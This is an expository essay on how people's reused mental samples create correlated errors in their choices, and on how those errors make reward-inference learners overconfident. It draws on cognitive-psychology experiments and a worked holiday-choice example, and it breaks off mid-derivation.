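# Correlated Errors in Human Choices and Overconfident Reward Estimates

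## From human choices to a reward estimate

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from the choices they make. A robot, recommendation system or language model needs some account of which outcomes its user values, and designers often struggle to write a correct one by hand. Researchers therefore use human behaviour as evidence, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes. This evidence can be a demonstration of the task, a choice between two options, or a shove that pushes a robot away. The learner uses it to estimate the reward, a numerical account of how much the person values each outcome.

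Nobody can observe a reward directly, so the learner needs a model of how rewards lead to choices. The usual model allows for mistakes but assumes each one is independent of the others. In practice, a person's mistakes may be correlated. Someone who decides by picturing a few scenes may reuse them for the next decision, and if the scenes were unrepresentative, both choices can be wrong in the same direction. A learner that treats the two choices as independent evidence will then be more confident than it should be.

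### Turning answers into probabilities

Much reward inference uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that shows its user two ways of carrying a mug of coffee and asks which one the user prefers. Comparisons are easy to answer, but each carries at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*), so a learner usually needs many. Language models also learn from comparisons. In the standard pipeline, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), people compare pairs of model outputs, developers fit a reward model to the results, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that score well.

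To connect comparisons with rewards, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two options. The probability that the person picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the rewards are equal, this gives a 50% chance of choosing A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, so the person usually picks the better option and makes mistakes most often when the two are close. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten to the reward of every outcome changes no prediction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to an added constant. The same rule extended to more than two options is the softmax choice model.

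The learner uses the formula to infer the reward from the answers. For each candidate reward, it computes a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers if that candidate were the true reward. It multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which is the probability it gave that candidate before seeing any answers. It then rescales these products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over possible rewards after seeing the answers.

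Two mirror-image candidates show how the evidence builds up. Suppose one candidate puts A ahead of B by d units and the other puts B ahead by d. An answer of "A" has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) if A leads and 1/(1 + e^d) if B leads. The first divided by the second is exactly e^d, so every answer of "A" multiplies the odds by that factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + d × (answers for A − answers for B)

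Every answer moves the total by the same amount. With d = 1 and an even prior, three answers for A raise the learner's confidence in A to 95%, and five raise it to 99.3%.

That confidence matters in practice because the robot of Bıyık and colleagues uses its posterior to choose its next question. It stops asking when no remaining question would yield enough information to justify the effort of answering it.

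### Independence given the reward

Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers requires an assumption. For answers q1 to qn and a reward r, it reads

P(q1, …, qn | r) = P(q1 | r) × … × P(qn | r)

This is independence given the reward, meaning that someone who already knows the reward learns nothing more about one answer from another. The product on the right is the independence likelihood. Bıyık and colleagues explain that, for a human, this means each response depends only on the current question and the reward. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) rely on the assumption in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, to update the posterior one answer at a time.

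Practice has changed little since. Merker and colleagues multiply the answers' probabilities in the same way, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) formally assumes that the answers are conditionally independent. When developers fit a single best reward, as they commonly do for language models, the product becomes a sum of logarithms, which Pukdee and colleagues give as the usual objective. This fit produces no posterior, but each answer still adds a separate term to the sum.

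The assumption is weaker than it may sound, because it allows answers to correlate. A person who loves the sea will probably choose the beach on Monday and again on Friday, so an observer who saw Monday's answer can better guess Friday's. The answers agree because both depend on the same reward, and without such agreement nobody could infer a reward from choices.

The problem is correlation between choices that remains after the reward is fixed. Suppose an observer knows that the person loves the sea but sees them vote for the mountains on Monday. If that vote makes another mountain vote on Friday more likely, something besides the reward connects the two answers. The independence likelihood doesn't account for this connection, so its effect ends up in the reward estimate.

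A shared set of imagined scenes is one possible source of correlated errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many paid raters' judgments in the same direction. They describe the standard approach as treating answers as noisy draws around one stable target, so that collecting more answers averages the noise away. Positive correlation between raters would lower the effective number of observations, so averaging would remove less of the noise. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect.

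### Deciding from a few imagined scenes

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the rate of mistakes but not their cause. Psychologists increasingly attribute these mistakes to mental sampling, in which a person thinks of possible outcomes and uses them to choose. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews half a dozen models of this type. The models differ in which outcomes come to mind most readily and in whether one imagined outcome influences the next.

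The small set of scenes or episodes behind a choice, called the deliberation sample, can come from memory or imagination. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives the example of a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. A player wondering about their chances can recall earlier throws or imagine new ones.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) calculates how well a person decides from a very small sample. The person has two possible actions, draws k possible states of the world and takes the action that does better in most of them. If each draw favours the better action with probability p, the person chooses that action with probability p after one draw and p³ + 3p²(1 − p) after three. At p = 0.7, the person chooses the better action 70% of the time with one draw, 78% with three and 84% with five.

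More draws help, but they take time that could go into other decisions. Suppose picturing a scene takes one second, a correct decision earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. The table gives the expected score for four minutes of deciding, assuming, as Vul and colleagues do, that every value of p is equally likely.

| Scenes per decision | Correct decisions | Points if acting takes 5 seconds | Points if acting takes 20 seconds |
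| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 70% | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 71% | 10.3 | 4.1 |

Even unlimited thought would only reach 75%, because the world stays uncertain. An action with p = 0.7 still turns out wrong three times in ten. The first scene brings two thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues found that with these payoffs, a person earns most by picturing only one scene whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as picturing a scene. They speculate that a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks.

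All this shows that small samples can be sensible, but not that people use them. As some support, people seem to sample more when more money is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments on predicting which of two outcomes would come next, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the money at stake and the number of samples that people's choices implied. On this account, someone clicking through hundreds of comparisons, each of little consequence, would have little reason to think long about any of them. Vul and colleagues do not extend their claim to graded judgments of likelihood or similarity, or to basic perception and movement, where people appear to use much more information.

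As further support, *Humans as intuitive classifiers* reports that models in which people rely on small samples of past experience won four contests in predicting human choices. Spicer and colleagues tried to observe the samples more directly. In two experiments with about fifty participants each, people spent two minutes typing out imagined results of a pair of monetary gambles and then chose between the gambles. They tended to pick the one whose imagined results were better on average. Spicer and colleagues acknowledge that typing out results on request may differ from what happens in an ordinary choice.

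*The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* (Mason, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested the small-sample account, in which people value things by consulting a few remembered episodes. Participants watched a sequence of seven numbers, recalled as many as they could and stated how much they would pay for another draw from the sequence. If the account is right, the average of the recalled numbers should predict the bid, but the average of all seven predicted it far better. The recalled numbers were the better predictor only on trials where recall came before the bid, and recalling them may have changed how people arrived at their price. People can apparently form an overall impression from more numbers than they can later recall, so the small-sample account probably fits some choices much better than others.

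### The sea or the mountains

A constructed example makes the problem concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.

To infer whether a person prefers seaside or mountain holidays, a learner asks them to make a series of choices, each between one seaside holiday and one mountain holiday. To answer, the person imagines holidays, each of which favours the sea or the mountains by one unit. The learner assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses. Under SEA, 70% of the holidays the person might imagine favour the sea, and under MOUNTAINS, 70% favour the mountains.

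Averaged over all scenes, SEA gives the sea an advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units, and the sign of this average is what the learner is after. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) has a helpful name for such a target, the "deliberative reward": the evaluation a person should reach after processing everything relevant. Under SEA, somebody who weighed every scene would answer "sea" each time. But this person draws three scenes and follows the majority, and so answers wrongly whenever two or three of them favour the mountains:

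3 × 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

A single answer is therefore right with probability 0.784. A Bradley-Terry chooser with a reward gap of 1.29 would be right equally often, so a single answer can't distinguish the two kinds of chooser. One answer of "sea" multiplies the odds on SEA by 0.784/0.216, or about 3.6, which adds 1.29 to the log odds.

The difference shows up over several answers. Suppose first that the person draws new scenes for every question. For a learner that does not know the reward, a first answer of "sea" raises the chance that the second is also "sea" from 50% to 66%. For an observer who knows that SEA is true, that chance is 78.4% regardless of the first answer. The answers are therefore correlated, but independent given the reward. Two answers of "sea" correctly raise the learner's probability that SEA is true to 93%.

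Now suppose the person answers the second question from the same three scenes. The second answer repeats the first, right or wrong, so the chance of two wrong answers under SEA is 21.6%, compared with 4.7% for fresh scenes. The repeat adds no evidence, so the learner should stay at 78.4%, but the independence likelihood raises it to 93%.

Sampling theory alone does not settle which case is more realistic. Zhu and colleagues assume that people generate a new set of examples, within limits, each time they answer a question, citing the variability of human behaviour as support. But Vul and colleagues argue, in effect, that thinking takes time and effort, so a person who faces several decisions based on the same information has good reason to reuse a sample.

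### The argument in five steps

Put together, these pieces suggest an argument about what can go wrong in reward inference:

1. People rest many of their choices on small samples of imagined or remembered scenes.
2. Such samples, or stored summaries of them, carry over from one choice to later ones.
3. A person's errors are therefore correlated even when the reward is fixed.
4. Learners multiply the likelihoods of the answers as if there were no such correlation.
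5. The posterior is therefore overconfident, and it can settle on a wrong reward.

The argument holds only if the person's samples are both small and reused. If the person draws a new small sample for every question, the errors are ordinary noise, which averages out over more answers. Reusing a large sample would also do little harm, since the majority of a hundred scenes would almost never give the wrong answer in the holiday example. The problem gets worse the longer the person keeps the same sample. Someone who pictures new holidays every morning might make matching mistakes all day, then give the learner some fresh evidence the next day. If the same three scenes come back for months, asking more questions will not help much.

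## How imagined scenes and memories carry over from one choice to the next

Sample reuse means basing a later choice on an earlier deliberation sample, or on a stored summary of it. Suppose someone choosing between a week in Cornwall and one in the Alps pictures a packed beach, a sunburnt child and a warm evening by the harbour. Two of the three scenes count against Cornwall, so the person picks the Alps. The same scenes may come back if the learner repeats the question an hour later, or if it asks a different one, such as whether to visit Crete or the Pyrenees, because beaches and harbours matter to that choice too.

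If people reuse scenes only when a question is repeated, a learner can avoid the resulting correlated errors by asking each question once. But if different questions also call up the same scenes, one unrepresentative set of scenes can skew answers throughout a questionnaire.

Psychologists have described at least four ways one choice could affect the next. People may resume a train of thought where it stopped, reuse a conclusion they stored, or recall the same episode again, or choosing may alter the memory. The evidence comes from quite different tasks, and none of the researchers set out to study reward inference.

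### Thoughts that start where the last one stopped

What comes to mind depends partly on what came to mind a moment ago. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) build a model of judgment on this observation in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*. In their main example, a viewer briefly sees a cloud of 24 dots on a screen and then says whether there were more than 25. In the model, the viewer considers one possible number at a time, perhaps 23, then 24, then 26. Each number counts as a vote for "more" or "fewer", and the viewer answers when one side leads by a set margin, such as two votes. If asked how many dots there were, the viewer reports the latest number to come to mind.

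When the person in the holiday example pictures fresh scenes, each scene is an independent draw, whereas each number in the sampler is a short step from the one before. Statisticians call this Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest version, the sampler starts from one hypothesis (here, a number of dots) and proposes a nearby one. It always moves to the new hypothesis if that one is more probable, but only some of the time if it is less probable. When it doesn't move, it counts the old hypothesis again. Over a long run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its probability.

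Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) explain in *The samplr package* that such algorithms are appealing because each step compares just two probabilities, so there is no need to work out the probability of every possible hypothesis first. The drawback is that neighbouring samples resemble one another, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent draws. The samples also depend on where the chain began.

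A single chain can also get stuck among similar hypotheses, much as someone listing animals may name many farm animals and never think of whales. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues therefore use a variant called Metropolis-coupled Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MC3, which runs several chains at once. One chain produces the samples while the others explore. When an exploring chain reaches a separate cluster of probable hypotheses, it is likely to swap places with the sampling chain, which then continues from there. The samples therefore move in small steps with an occasional large jump.

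Researchers chose MC3 because it matches the way people's errors drift when they estimate the same thing hundreds of times. To measure the drift, researchers split a series of estimates into slow and fast fluctuations and compare their strength. If the errors were independent, slow and fast fluctuations would be equally strong. If each estimate depended only on the last, as in a random walk, the strength would fall with the square of the frequency. People's estimates usually lie between these extremes, close to 1/f noise, in which halving the frequency roughly doubles the strength. *Noise in Cognition* points out that each error then depends on many earlier errors, not just the latest.

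Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, looked for this pattern in two tasks. In one, people listened to a steady beat and then tapped it out from memory up to 1,030 times. Of the 30 participants analyzed, 21 showed 1/f noise. In the other, ten people typed animal names as they came to mind for up to an hour, and the pauses between names showed 1/f noise for nine of them. Earlier work had found that the pattern disappears when people press a button whenever a target appears, so it probably comes from thinking rather than from moving the finger.

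The evidence for MC3 is more mixed. Of the three algorithms that Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues compared, MC3 fitted 28 of the 30 tappers best. But for the animal names, it fitted only three of the ten people best, and a plain single chain fitted the other seven best. Most predictions of the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler don't depend on MC3, however, because they require only that samples move in local steps and resemble their neighbours.

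In the sampler, successive questions are linked because the chain for each new question starts from the last sample of the previous one. In one trial from samplr's *Simulations of the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the screen holds 21 dots and the chain ends at about 20.3. The next screen holds 25 dots, but the chain starts from 20.3 and takes only five samples, so its estimate is 20.6. Choosing a new starting point for every trial breaks the link, and taking more samples would weaken it because the chain would have time to move away from its starting point.

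The model also includes a more direct form of reuse. When people first say whether a quantity is above some number and then estimate it, the number affects their estimate. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues cite experiments in which numbers far from the truth pulled estimates towards them and numbers close to the truth pushed estimates away. They explain both effects by assuming that people use the same samples for both answers. If the number is far from the truth, the chain of samples starts there and stops before it has moved far enough. If the number is close, people keep sampling until clearly more samples fall on one side of it, which skews their estimate towards that side. This is indirect evidence that people reuse samples between different questions, since nobody observed the samples. The two questions also concerned the same object, and one came directly after the other.

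The long-range drift, by contrast, comes from people repeating one task in a session of at most about an hour. It would carry over to a different question only if people drew on the same hypotheses to answer both, as they might for two questions about seaside holidays.

Reward inference mostly concerns people's preferences rather than perceptual estimates, such as how many dots they saw. *Mental Sampling in Preferential Choice* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the sampler to preferences. The sampler's predictions closely matched people's choices, though the leading models still performed better. The sampler covers more types of response than those models, including reaction times, confidence and the value people put on an option. A good fit to choices does not by itself show that the last scene someone imagines when making one choice becomes the first scene they imagine for the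 next.

Anyone who fits the sampler to data has the same problem as a reward learner. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues warn that standard likelihood methods assume trials are independent, but their model implies they are correlated. They suggest simulating the model and comparing its output with human answers in groups.

### Stored conclusions

People can also skip the sampling and use a conclusion they have already reached. Cognitive scientists call this amortized inference, because it spreads the work of one calculation over several questions.

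Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested the idea with a story about bribery in an army. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior has stayed loyal. Participants judged whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates had done. They also judged whether the general had defected, given what the same two subordinates and one other officer had done. The first judgment can be used as an intermediate step in working out the second.

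Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer about the middle-ranking officer into the correct formula for the general and checked whether the result predicted their answer about the general. The correlation was 0.28 among the 73 people who judged the officer first, and −0.11 and not significant among another 73 who judged the general first. In a second experiment, people were faster to judge the general if they had already judged the officer. The order effect is good evidence that people used their earlier answer, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the later answer.

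Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, went further by manipulating the first answer. They asked 84 people to imagine that a friend was looking at a photo and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. Participants estimated the chance that the photo also contained an object beginning with C, and then the chance that it contained one beginning with C or R. The first question gave either no examples, typical ones ("chair, computer, curtain") or unlikely ones ("cannon, cow, canoe"), with any examples followed by "or any other object beginning with C". The second question was worded the same way for everyone.

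All three versions have the same correct answer, but typical examples raised people's estimates and unlikely ones lowered them. On the sampling account, people start from the examples they are given. Someone who starts from a chair goes on to think of other things found near tables, while someone who starts from a cow soon moves on to things that do not begin with C.

The unlikely examples also lowered answers to the second question, even though that question did not mention them. The typical examples had no detectable effect on those answers. Each person's two answers correlated at 0.55 on average. Some correlation would be expected even without reuse, because anyone who thinks C objects are likely should also think that C or R objects are likely. The effect of the wording is stronger evidence of reuse because Dasgupta and colleagues assigned the versions at random.

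Dasgupta and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 80 people, to test what carries over from the first question to the second. People might keep the raw samples and add new ones to them, or keep only a summary, such as "about 30% for C". The researchers had participants memorise a string of digits during one of the two questions. This takes up attention, so people should draw fewer samples for that question. If people carry raw samples forward, memorising digits during the first question should weaken its influence on the second answer, because there are fewer samples to carry. If they carry a summary, doing so should strengthen that influence, because a summary of fewer samples stays closer to the misleading examples.

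The influence was strongest when the digits came during the first question, with an effect size of 0.8 compared with 0.56 when they came during the second. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people store summaries, but I treat this as tentative because it rests on the order of these effect sizes and on simulations of the two strategies.

Dasgupta and colleagues also removed the overlap in half of the second questions by asking about "T or R" instead of "C or R". The correlation between a person's two answers fell from 0.41 to 0.15, and the examples no longer had a reliable effect. People apparently reuse a conclusion when it is part of the new question and otherwise start again.

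This experiment also helps to distinguish reusing a stored conclusion from continuing an earlier train of thought. When people memorised digits while answering the second question, they remembered the digits better if the two questions overlapped, which suggests that the second question took less effort. Reusing a finished answer would save effort, but starting a new chain of samples where the old one ended would not, since the person would still have to draw just as many samples.

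A stored summary preserves an error because it keeps the verdict without the scenes behind it. In the holiday example, a person under SEA who pictures two scenes favouring the mountains and one favouring the sea reaches the wrong verdict. If they remember all three scenes and later picture two more, there is a 49% chance (0.7²) that both new scenes favour the sea and reverse the majority. Across all wrong verdicts, two extra scenes would correct about 43%, because they cannot reverse the majority in the rarer case where all three original scenes favoured the mountains. Someone who remembers only "I prefer the mountains" cannot combine new scenes with the old ones, so they will repeat the mistake until they think the matter through again.

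These experiments found a link between people's answers to different questions that share a part, which is the more troubling case for a learner. However, Dasgupta and colleagues asked the second question immediately after the first, so they showed that the link lasts for seconds but did not test whether it lasts for hours.

### Remembered episodes

Memories can last much longer than a train of thought. Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) examined whether people choose by recalling particular past experiences in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*. They first fitted two models to data from 20 people, who had each made 300 choices among four slot machines with slowly changing payoffs. One model kept a running average of each machine's payoffs. The other drew a single past payoff for each machine, usually a recent one, and compared those. The single-payoff model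 fitted every person's choices better, and drawing more payoffs did not improve the fit.

The second experiment tried to control which episodes people recalled, because a better fit does not show this. Participants made 130 choices between two machines and won or lost $5 each time. Each choice also produced a "ticket" with its own photograph of an everyday object. Occasionally, participants were shown a photograph and said whether they had seen it before. The old photographs came from choices made an average of 39 trials earlier, so the payoffs from those choices should have had almost no effect on a running average.

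After a reminder of a winning ticket, people were more likely to choose the machine it came from, and after a reminder of a losing ticket they were more likely to choose the other one. The effect was about as large as that of a payoff received two or three trials earlier. In the fitted model, people had on average a 44% chance of consulting the episode they had been reminded of. The model with sampled episodes fitted 19 of the 21 participants better than the running average did.

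These results may not generalise far. Bornstein and colleagues excluded nine of their 30 participants, mostly for choosing one machine almost all the time, and participants earned more if they memorised the tickets. In Mason and colleagues' experiment, recalled numbers predicted bids best only when participants recalled them before bidding, so an episode may influence a choice most when something has just brought it to mind.

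The model of Bornstein and colleagues also makes a new draw from memory for every choice, so it does not assume reuse, but separate draws can still pick the same episode. In the four-machine data, the average fitted weight on a machine's latest payoff was 0.73, and each earlier payoff had about a quarter of the weight of the one after it. If a person decided twice with no new payoff in between, two independent draws with these weights would pick the same episode about 57% of the time. Someone answering a series of comparisons usually receives no payoff between them, so nothing new displaces the old episodes. A small or lopsided store of memories can therefore produce matching errors even if the person makes a fresh draw each time.

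The experiment shows that an episode can affect a choice dozens of trials later in the same session. All of those choices were between the same two machines, so the result links only repeats of one question. Because the cue was an incidental photograph, any two different questions that contain the same reminder might also bring back the same episode, but Bornstein and colleagues did not test this.

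### Choices that alter memory

Choosing can also change what a person remembers. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, taught people to associate unfamiliar Japanese characters with foods they liked a lot, moderately or very little. Each food had two characters, which were therefore equal in value. Participants then chose repeatedly between one character for the best-liked food and one for the moderately liked food, without receiving or seeing the food. Finally, they chose between the characters in every possible pair.

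In the first experiment, 40 participants favoured the character they had chosen before over its twin, and avoided the one they had passed over. If choosing had no effect, they would have treated twins alike. The effect sizes were 0.85 and 0.70 on Cohen's U3, where 0.5 means no difference. A second experiment replaced the best food with the worst, so people mostly chose the character for the middling food. They later favoured that character (0.68) and avoided the character for the worst food (0.66).

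Luettgau and colleagues then predicted that the two effects would cancel if people chose a character about as often as they rejected it, and they found no significant change in a third experiment. In reward inference, many options also win some comparisons and lose others, so the options that always win or always lose would be the most affected.

A fourth experiment tested whether people had simply learned a rule such as "pick this one". Some characters had appeared with their food 80% of the time and others 20%. Among characters they had already chosen, people still preferred the one with the stronger link to its food, which such a rule would not predict. The result for rejected characters was unclear. A fifth experiment, in a brain scanner, reproduced the gain for chosen characters but not the loss for rejected ones. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that seeing the original pairings again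 in the scanner had restored the weakened memories. People with a larger preference for the chosen character tended to show a stronger link between that character and its food in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

The way participants were selected may explain part of the effect. Luettgau and colleagues kept only people who had picked the more valuable character at least half the time in the first round of choices. This removes people who had learned that character's value poorly, but not people who had learned its twin's value poorly, so it biases the comparison towards the chosen character. This bias can't explain much of the effect in the first experiment, where the effect was largest and the rule excluded only two of 49 people.

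Older research on this question had more serious problems. In the usual design, people ranked some objects, chose between two of them and ranked them all again. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) shows that the rankings can appear to shift towards the chosen object even if nobody's preferences change, because having to choose makes people think more carefully. People may also remember their choice and try to be consistent with it. In the experiments of Luettgau and colleagues, chosen and rejected characters moved in opposite directions, which extra thought or exposure can't easily explain. A psychologist may want to separate the wish to be consistent from a change in memory, but both cause the same problem for a reward learner, because a repeated answer adds no evidence.

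In the first experiment, the preference for chosen characters came mainly from choices between twins, a pair that people had not faced before. The effect therefore extends to new questions that share an option with an old one. The final choices came soon after the earlier ones, so the experiments don't establish how long the effect lasts. Luettgau and colleagues mention long-term changes in a related procedure, in which people come to prefer certain items after pressing a button when those items appear.

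### The block and the reuse probability

A simple model of reuse in the holiday example divides the person's choices into blocks of consecutive choices. At the start of each block, the person pictures a new sample of three holidays and remembers either the holidays or only which side won. For each choice in the block, they rely on this stored sample with probability c, called the reuse probability. Otherwise, they picture three new holidays and then forget them.

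At c = 0 every answer is a fresh decision, and at c = 1 every answer in the block is the same. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on randomness in choice, allows for the same range when people face one problem several times.

Two answers share the stored sample only if both rely on it, which happens with probability c². A single answer is wrong 21.6% of the time under SEA, whatever the value of c, so the chance that two answers in the same block are both wrong is

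P(both wrong) = c² × 0.216 + (1 − c²) × 0.216²

The table extends this to five answers. Its numbers are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

| Reuse probability c | One answer wrong | Two out of two wrong | Five out of five wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.6% | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 21.6% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 21.6% | 15.5% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

The first column of percentages never changes, so a learner can't detect reuse from how often people make mistakes. Reuse is most dangerous in long runs, because moving from no reuse to c = 0.5 nearly doubles the chance of two matching errors but makes five matching errors almost forty times as likely.

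None of the experiments above measured c. They suggest that it depends on the questions, since people in the photo task reused their first answer much more when the second question contained it. A learner that asks about twenty variations of one choice may therefore face a higher c than one that keeps changing the subject. The length of a block is even less certain. The experiments followed people for between a few seconds and about an hour, so they don't show whether a sample carries over to the next day.

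The experiments involved dots, rhythms, probabilities, slot machines and snacks, while the comparisons that train AI systems often concern two pieces of text or two robot movements. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has both in front of them and may not need to imagine much. Someone judging how a robot carries coffee might picture a spill, and might picture it again when judging the next pair of movements. The photo and slot-machine results make this a reasonable guess, but those experiments did not test it.

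The model simplifies the psychology in two ways that affect its predictions. It makes reuse all or nothing, whereas a train of thought drifts gradually from its starting point. It also assumes that earlier answers don't affect new scenes. If choosing the mountains strengthens a person's memories of what they like about mountains, as the results of Luettgau and colleagues suggest it could, even newly imagined holidays will lean towards the earlier choice. Matching errors could then continue after the person has forgotten the original three scenes.

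## Persistent error compared with random noise, fixed bias and real preference

Suppose the person in the holiday example picks the mountains on Monday morning and again on Monday afternoon. They may have reused an unlucky set of scenes, or they may just like mountains. A learner that fully trusts both answers risks counting one mistake twice, but it could never learn people's real preferences if it dismissed every repeated answer as reuse.

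### What makes an error persistent

A persistent error is a mistake that recurs across choices because the person has not redrawn the sample that caused it. In the holiday example, an answer is a mistake if it goes against the average of all the scenes the person might imagine, so under SEA every answer of "mountains" is a mistake. The mistake is likely to recur until the person draws a new sample, which could correct it.

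How likely this is depends on the reuse probability c. At c = 0.5, someone whose stored sample favours the mountains gets 61% of the questions in that block wrong. They answer half the questions from the stored sample and get all of those wrong, along with 21.6% of the rest. Someone whose stored sample favours the sea gets only 11% wrong. The answers are independent given both the reward and the stored sample, but not given the reward alone. The error correlation ρ between two answers is c² within a block, or 0.25 here, and zero between blocks.

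### Other reasons for the same answer

Softmax noise is drawn independently for each choice, so past mistakes don't help predict future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. Given the commuter's reward, a softmax model still confidently predicts that the commuter will take the best route on day five.

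A fixed bias does recur, but no new sample will remove it. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, show the difference in people's probability estimates. Basing an estimate on a few remembered cases makes it vary without shifting its average. But in one of the models they compare, people also misread each remembered case with probability d. The average estimate of a probability p then becomes (1 − 2d)p + d. With d at 10%, someone for whom 70% of scenes favour the sea would estimate 66% on average, however many scenes they recalled. The data better supported a different explanation of the bias, that people adjust their estimates to allow for having a small sample.

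People can share a bias and also have individual biases of their own. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) separated the two using 1.2 million guesses from visitors to Dutch casinos, who estimated the number of objects in a large transparent container. The shared bias remained even when all the guesses for a year were combined, with a geometric mean that was 19% too low in 2013 and 86% too high in 2015. Averaging one person's guesses also left that person's own bias, so even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only about as accurate as the average of two people's guesses.

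A reused sample acts like a personal bias while it lasts and like random noise over the long run. The casino guesses suggest this kind of error. A person's first two guesses correlated at more than 0.8 when they entered both at once, but at only about 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. Everyone was guessing the same number, so the correlation must come from errors common to a person's two guesses, not from differences in taste. On a simple reading, about half of the variation in errors lasted for weeks, and roughly another 30% lasted for only one sitting. However, players chose when to guess again and could talk to each other between guesses, so van Dolder and van den Assem advise some caution about the effect of delay.

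The remaining explanations don't involve a faulty sample. The person may have a stable taste for mountains, in which case the answer is correct. They may have changed their mind, perhaps because they took up climbing, so the reward itself differs from last year's. Or they may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

The table shows what to expect after an answer of "mountains" if only one explanation applies. For softmax noise, persistent error and shared bias, it assumes that SEA is true.

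| Reason for the answer | Same question at once | Same question weeks later | Related question | After a reminder of other scenes | Someone else answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax noise | Probably "sea" | Probably "sea" | Separate chance of a mistake | No effect | Separate chance of a mistake |
| Persistent error | Usually "mountains" | Probably "sea", if the person has drawn a new sample | Same mistake if the question calls up the same scenes | May switch to "sea" | Separate chance of a mistake |
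| Shared bias | Still leans to "mountains" | Still leans to "mountains" | Same lean where the bias applies | Changes only if the reminder corrects the bias | Same lean |
| Stable personal taste | "Mountains" | "Mountains" | Follows the taste | Little change | Depends on their own taste |
| Real change of mind | "Mountains" | "Mountains", unless the taste changes again | Follows the new taste | Little change | Depends on their own taste |
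| Repeating an answer to seem consistent | "Mountains" | May change once the person forgets | Same only if the person sees the connection | Little change while the person remembers | No effect |

A change of mind and a new sample can both turn a run of "mountains" into a run of "sea". A real change of mind should last, but someone who keeps drawing new samples will sometimes switch back, because under SEA each new sample has a 21.6% chance of favouring the mountains.

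Repeating a question immediately is the easiest of these tests, but people may vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between the same two lotteries several times. When the repeats were far apart, 90% of participants changed at least one answer. When the question came three times in a row, and participants had been told it would, 71% still did. A person who always answered from a single sample would never change their answer across the consecutive repeats. About 23% of participants changed answers only when the repeats were far apart, as this would predict, but 61% changed in both cases. In a later questionnaire, most people who had switched during the consecutive repeats said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge.

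Almost all of these changes occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and participants knew that only one randomly chosen round would count for payment. Someone answering questions about holidays may have less reason to hedge. Still, in smaller follow-up experiments, 34% of people varied their answers about receiving money sooner or later, and 42% varied their answers about dividing money among participants. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the person thought of new scenes.

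Reminders can also push people towards a new mistake. In Bornstein and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, a reminder of a single winning ticket drew people to the machine it came from. A fairer test would remind the holidaymaker of good and bad experiences in both places. If that changes the answer, the original scenes were probably unrepresentative.

### Why a single answer cannot show reuse

The softmax choice model often includes an inverse temperature, β, which multiplies the difference in reward. The higher it is, the fewer mistakes the model predicts. In the holiday example, SEA gives the sea an advantage of 0.4 units, so the chance of a correct answer is

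P("sea" | SEA) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4β))

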